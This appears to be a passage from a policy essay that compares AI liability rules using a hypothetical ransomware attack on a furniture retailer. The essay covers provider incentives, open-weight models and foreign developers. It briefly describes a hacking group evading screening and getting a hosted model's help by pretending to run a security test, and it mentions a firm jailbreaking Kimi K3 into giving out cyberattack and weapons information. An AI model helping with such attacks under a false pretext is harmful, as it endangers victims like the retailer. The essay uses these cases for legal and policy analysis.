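Suppose a hacking group on OFAC's sanctions list uses a front company to buy access to an American provider's hosted model for $2,000 a month. The provider has good screening and safeguards, but the front company gets past both. The group tells the model it is testing a client's security, then uses the model to break into a furniture retailer and encrypt the retailer's files. The retailer loses $50 million, and nobody can collect from the hackers.

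| Rule | Who bears the $50 million | What a careful provider would change |
|---|---|---|
| Current negligence law | The retailer | Nothing |
| ARCH Act | The retailer, unless the attack meets a catastrophe threshold | It would take most care with infrastructure and mass harm |
| Weil's strict liability | The provider, perhaps with punitive damages | It would refuse or charge more for risky uses |
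| CLAIM Act | The provider, if the rule covers attacks that users order | The same |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | The retailer | It would keep proof of its safeguards |
| AI LEAD Act | The retailer, unless the model was defective | It would document its tests and design choices |
| EU directive | The retailer, because companies can't claim | Nothing for this kind of loss |
| White House framework | The retailer | Nothing |
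| Ball's safe harbour | The retailer | It would do what its certificate requires |

OFAC could penalise the provider under any of these rules. The base penalty for a year's payments in an ordinary case would be at most $120,000, as with the Dubai front, and the retailer would receive none of it.

Under the ARCH Act, the provider's liability depends heavily on who the victim is. A furniture shop probably isn't critical infrastructure, and its $50 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. The shop might still have a claim if other attacks in the same year took total property damage past $1 billion, although lost sales may not count as property damage. If the same group shut down a chain of hospitals instead, the provider could owe the full $50 million, and the state could seek uncapped civil penalties, even though the provider would have been just as careful.

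Strict liability for all damages would change which accounts the provider can profitably sell. If one account in 100,000 leads to an attack like this each year despite reasonable care, the expected liability is $500 per account. The provider would still profit from a business account that earns it $5,000 a year, but it would lose money on a personal account that earns $100. OFAC's $120,000 penalty, even if it were certain, would add only $1.20 per account and have almost no effect on which accounts are profitable.

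The provider would probably keep some cheap accounts open, but it could remove the features that help with hacking or limit them to customers whose identity it has verified. Society gains from removing those features if they are worth $50 a year to the average personal user, but loses if they are worth $2,000. The provider would remove them in either case because it compares the $500 with its own profit of $100. Students, hobbyists and independent security testers would be most likely to lose out.

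The best argument for strict liability is that it rewards safeguards that courts don't yet expect. Under the strict rule, a provider that invents a check that halves the risk saves $250 per account. Under negligence, the provider already pays nothing for these attacks, so the check saves it nothing and may raise the standard that courts apply to it later. This advantage of strict liability could be large in a field where safeguards improve every few months.

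Strict liability could also make the retailer less careful. If the provider will pay, the retailer has less reason to keep good backups or fix known flaws, and the ARCH Act has no provision that reduces damages for a careless victim. A court or legislature could add one, which would matter more here than for most dangerous activities because a company can do much more to protect itself from hackers than from a neighbour's explosives.

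Strict liability could also lead developers to compete with their own customers, which Kahn (2026) lists among its downsides in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*. A developer that sells model access to a security-testing company may not be able to see who that company's clients are. If the developer must pay for what those clients do, it may prefer to offer security testing itself, so that it can check the clients and keep the profits.

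### Open weights and foreign models

If the hacking group downloads an open-weight model, liability can influence only the developer's decision to publish it. The ARCH Act makes the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release. This is nominally milder than its rule for hosted models, which has no foreseeability condition or time limit. But it is easy to foresee that hackers will use a model that is good at hacking, so the foreseeability condition would rarely help the developer.

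A developer that expects such liability may keep its best models on its own servers. Kahn also counts possible harm to open-source AI as a downside. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks they are more likely to do the opposite, according to 葉. He may still be right, but Anthropic sells access to hosted models and would benefit if fewer rivals gave theirs away.

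American liability would have much less influence on developers abroad. The British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks, terrorist plots and biological weapons. The ARCH Act covers any model used from within the state, whoever made it. But a victim who won a $50 million judgment against a Chinese developer with no American assets would probably never collect the money.

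The AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from deploying AI in the United States unless they named an agent there to accept service of lawsuits. This would make it easier for victims to sue foreign companies that want American customers, but it wouldn't make an insolvent company pay or stop a hacker in North Korea from downloading a model.

The benefit of any of these rules depends partly on how far American hosted models are ahead of free foreign ones. If a free foreign model can break into the retailer just as well, a strict rule leads the hackers to switch to it, the retailer still loses $50 million, and lawful users of the American model lose features needlessly. If only the American model can do it, the provider's refusal may prevent the attack. This favours applying the strictest rules to new and unusually dangerous capabilities, and reviewing those rules as free models catch up.
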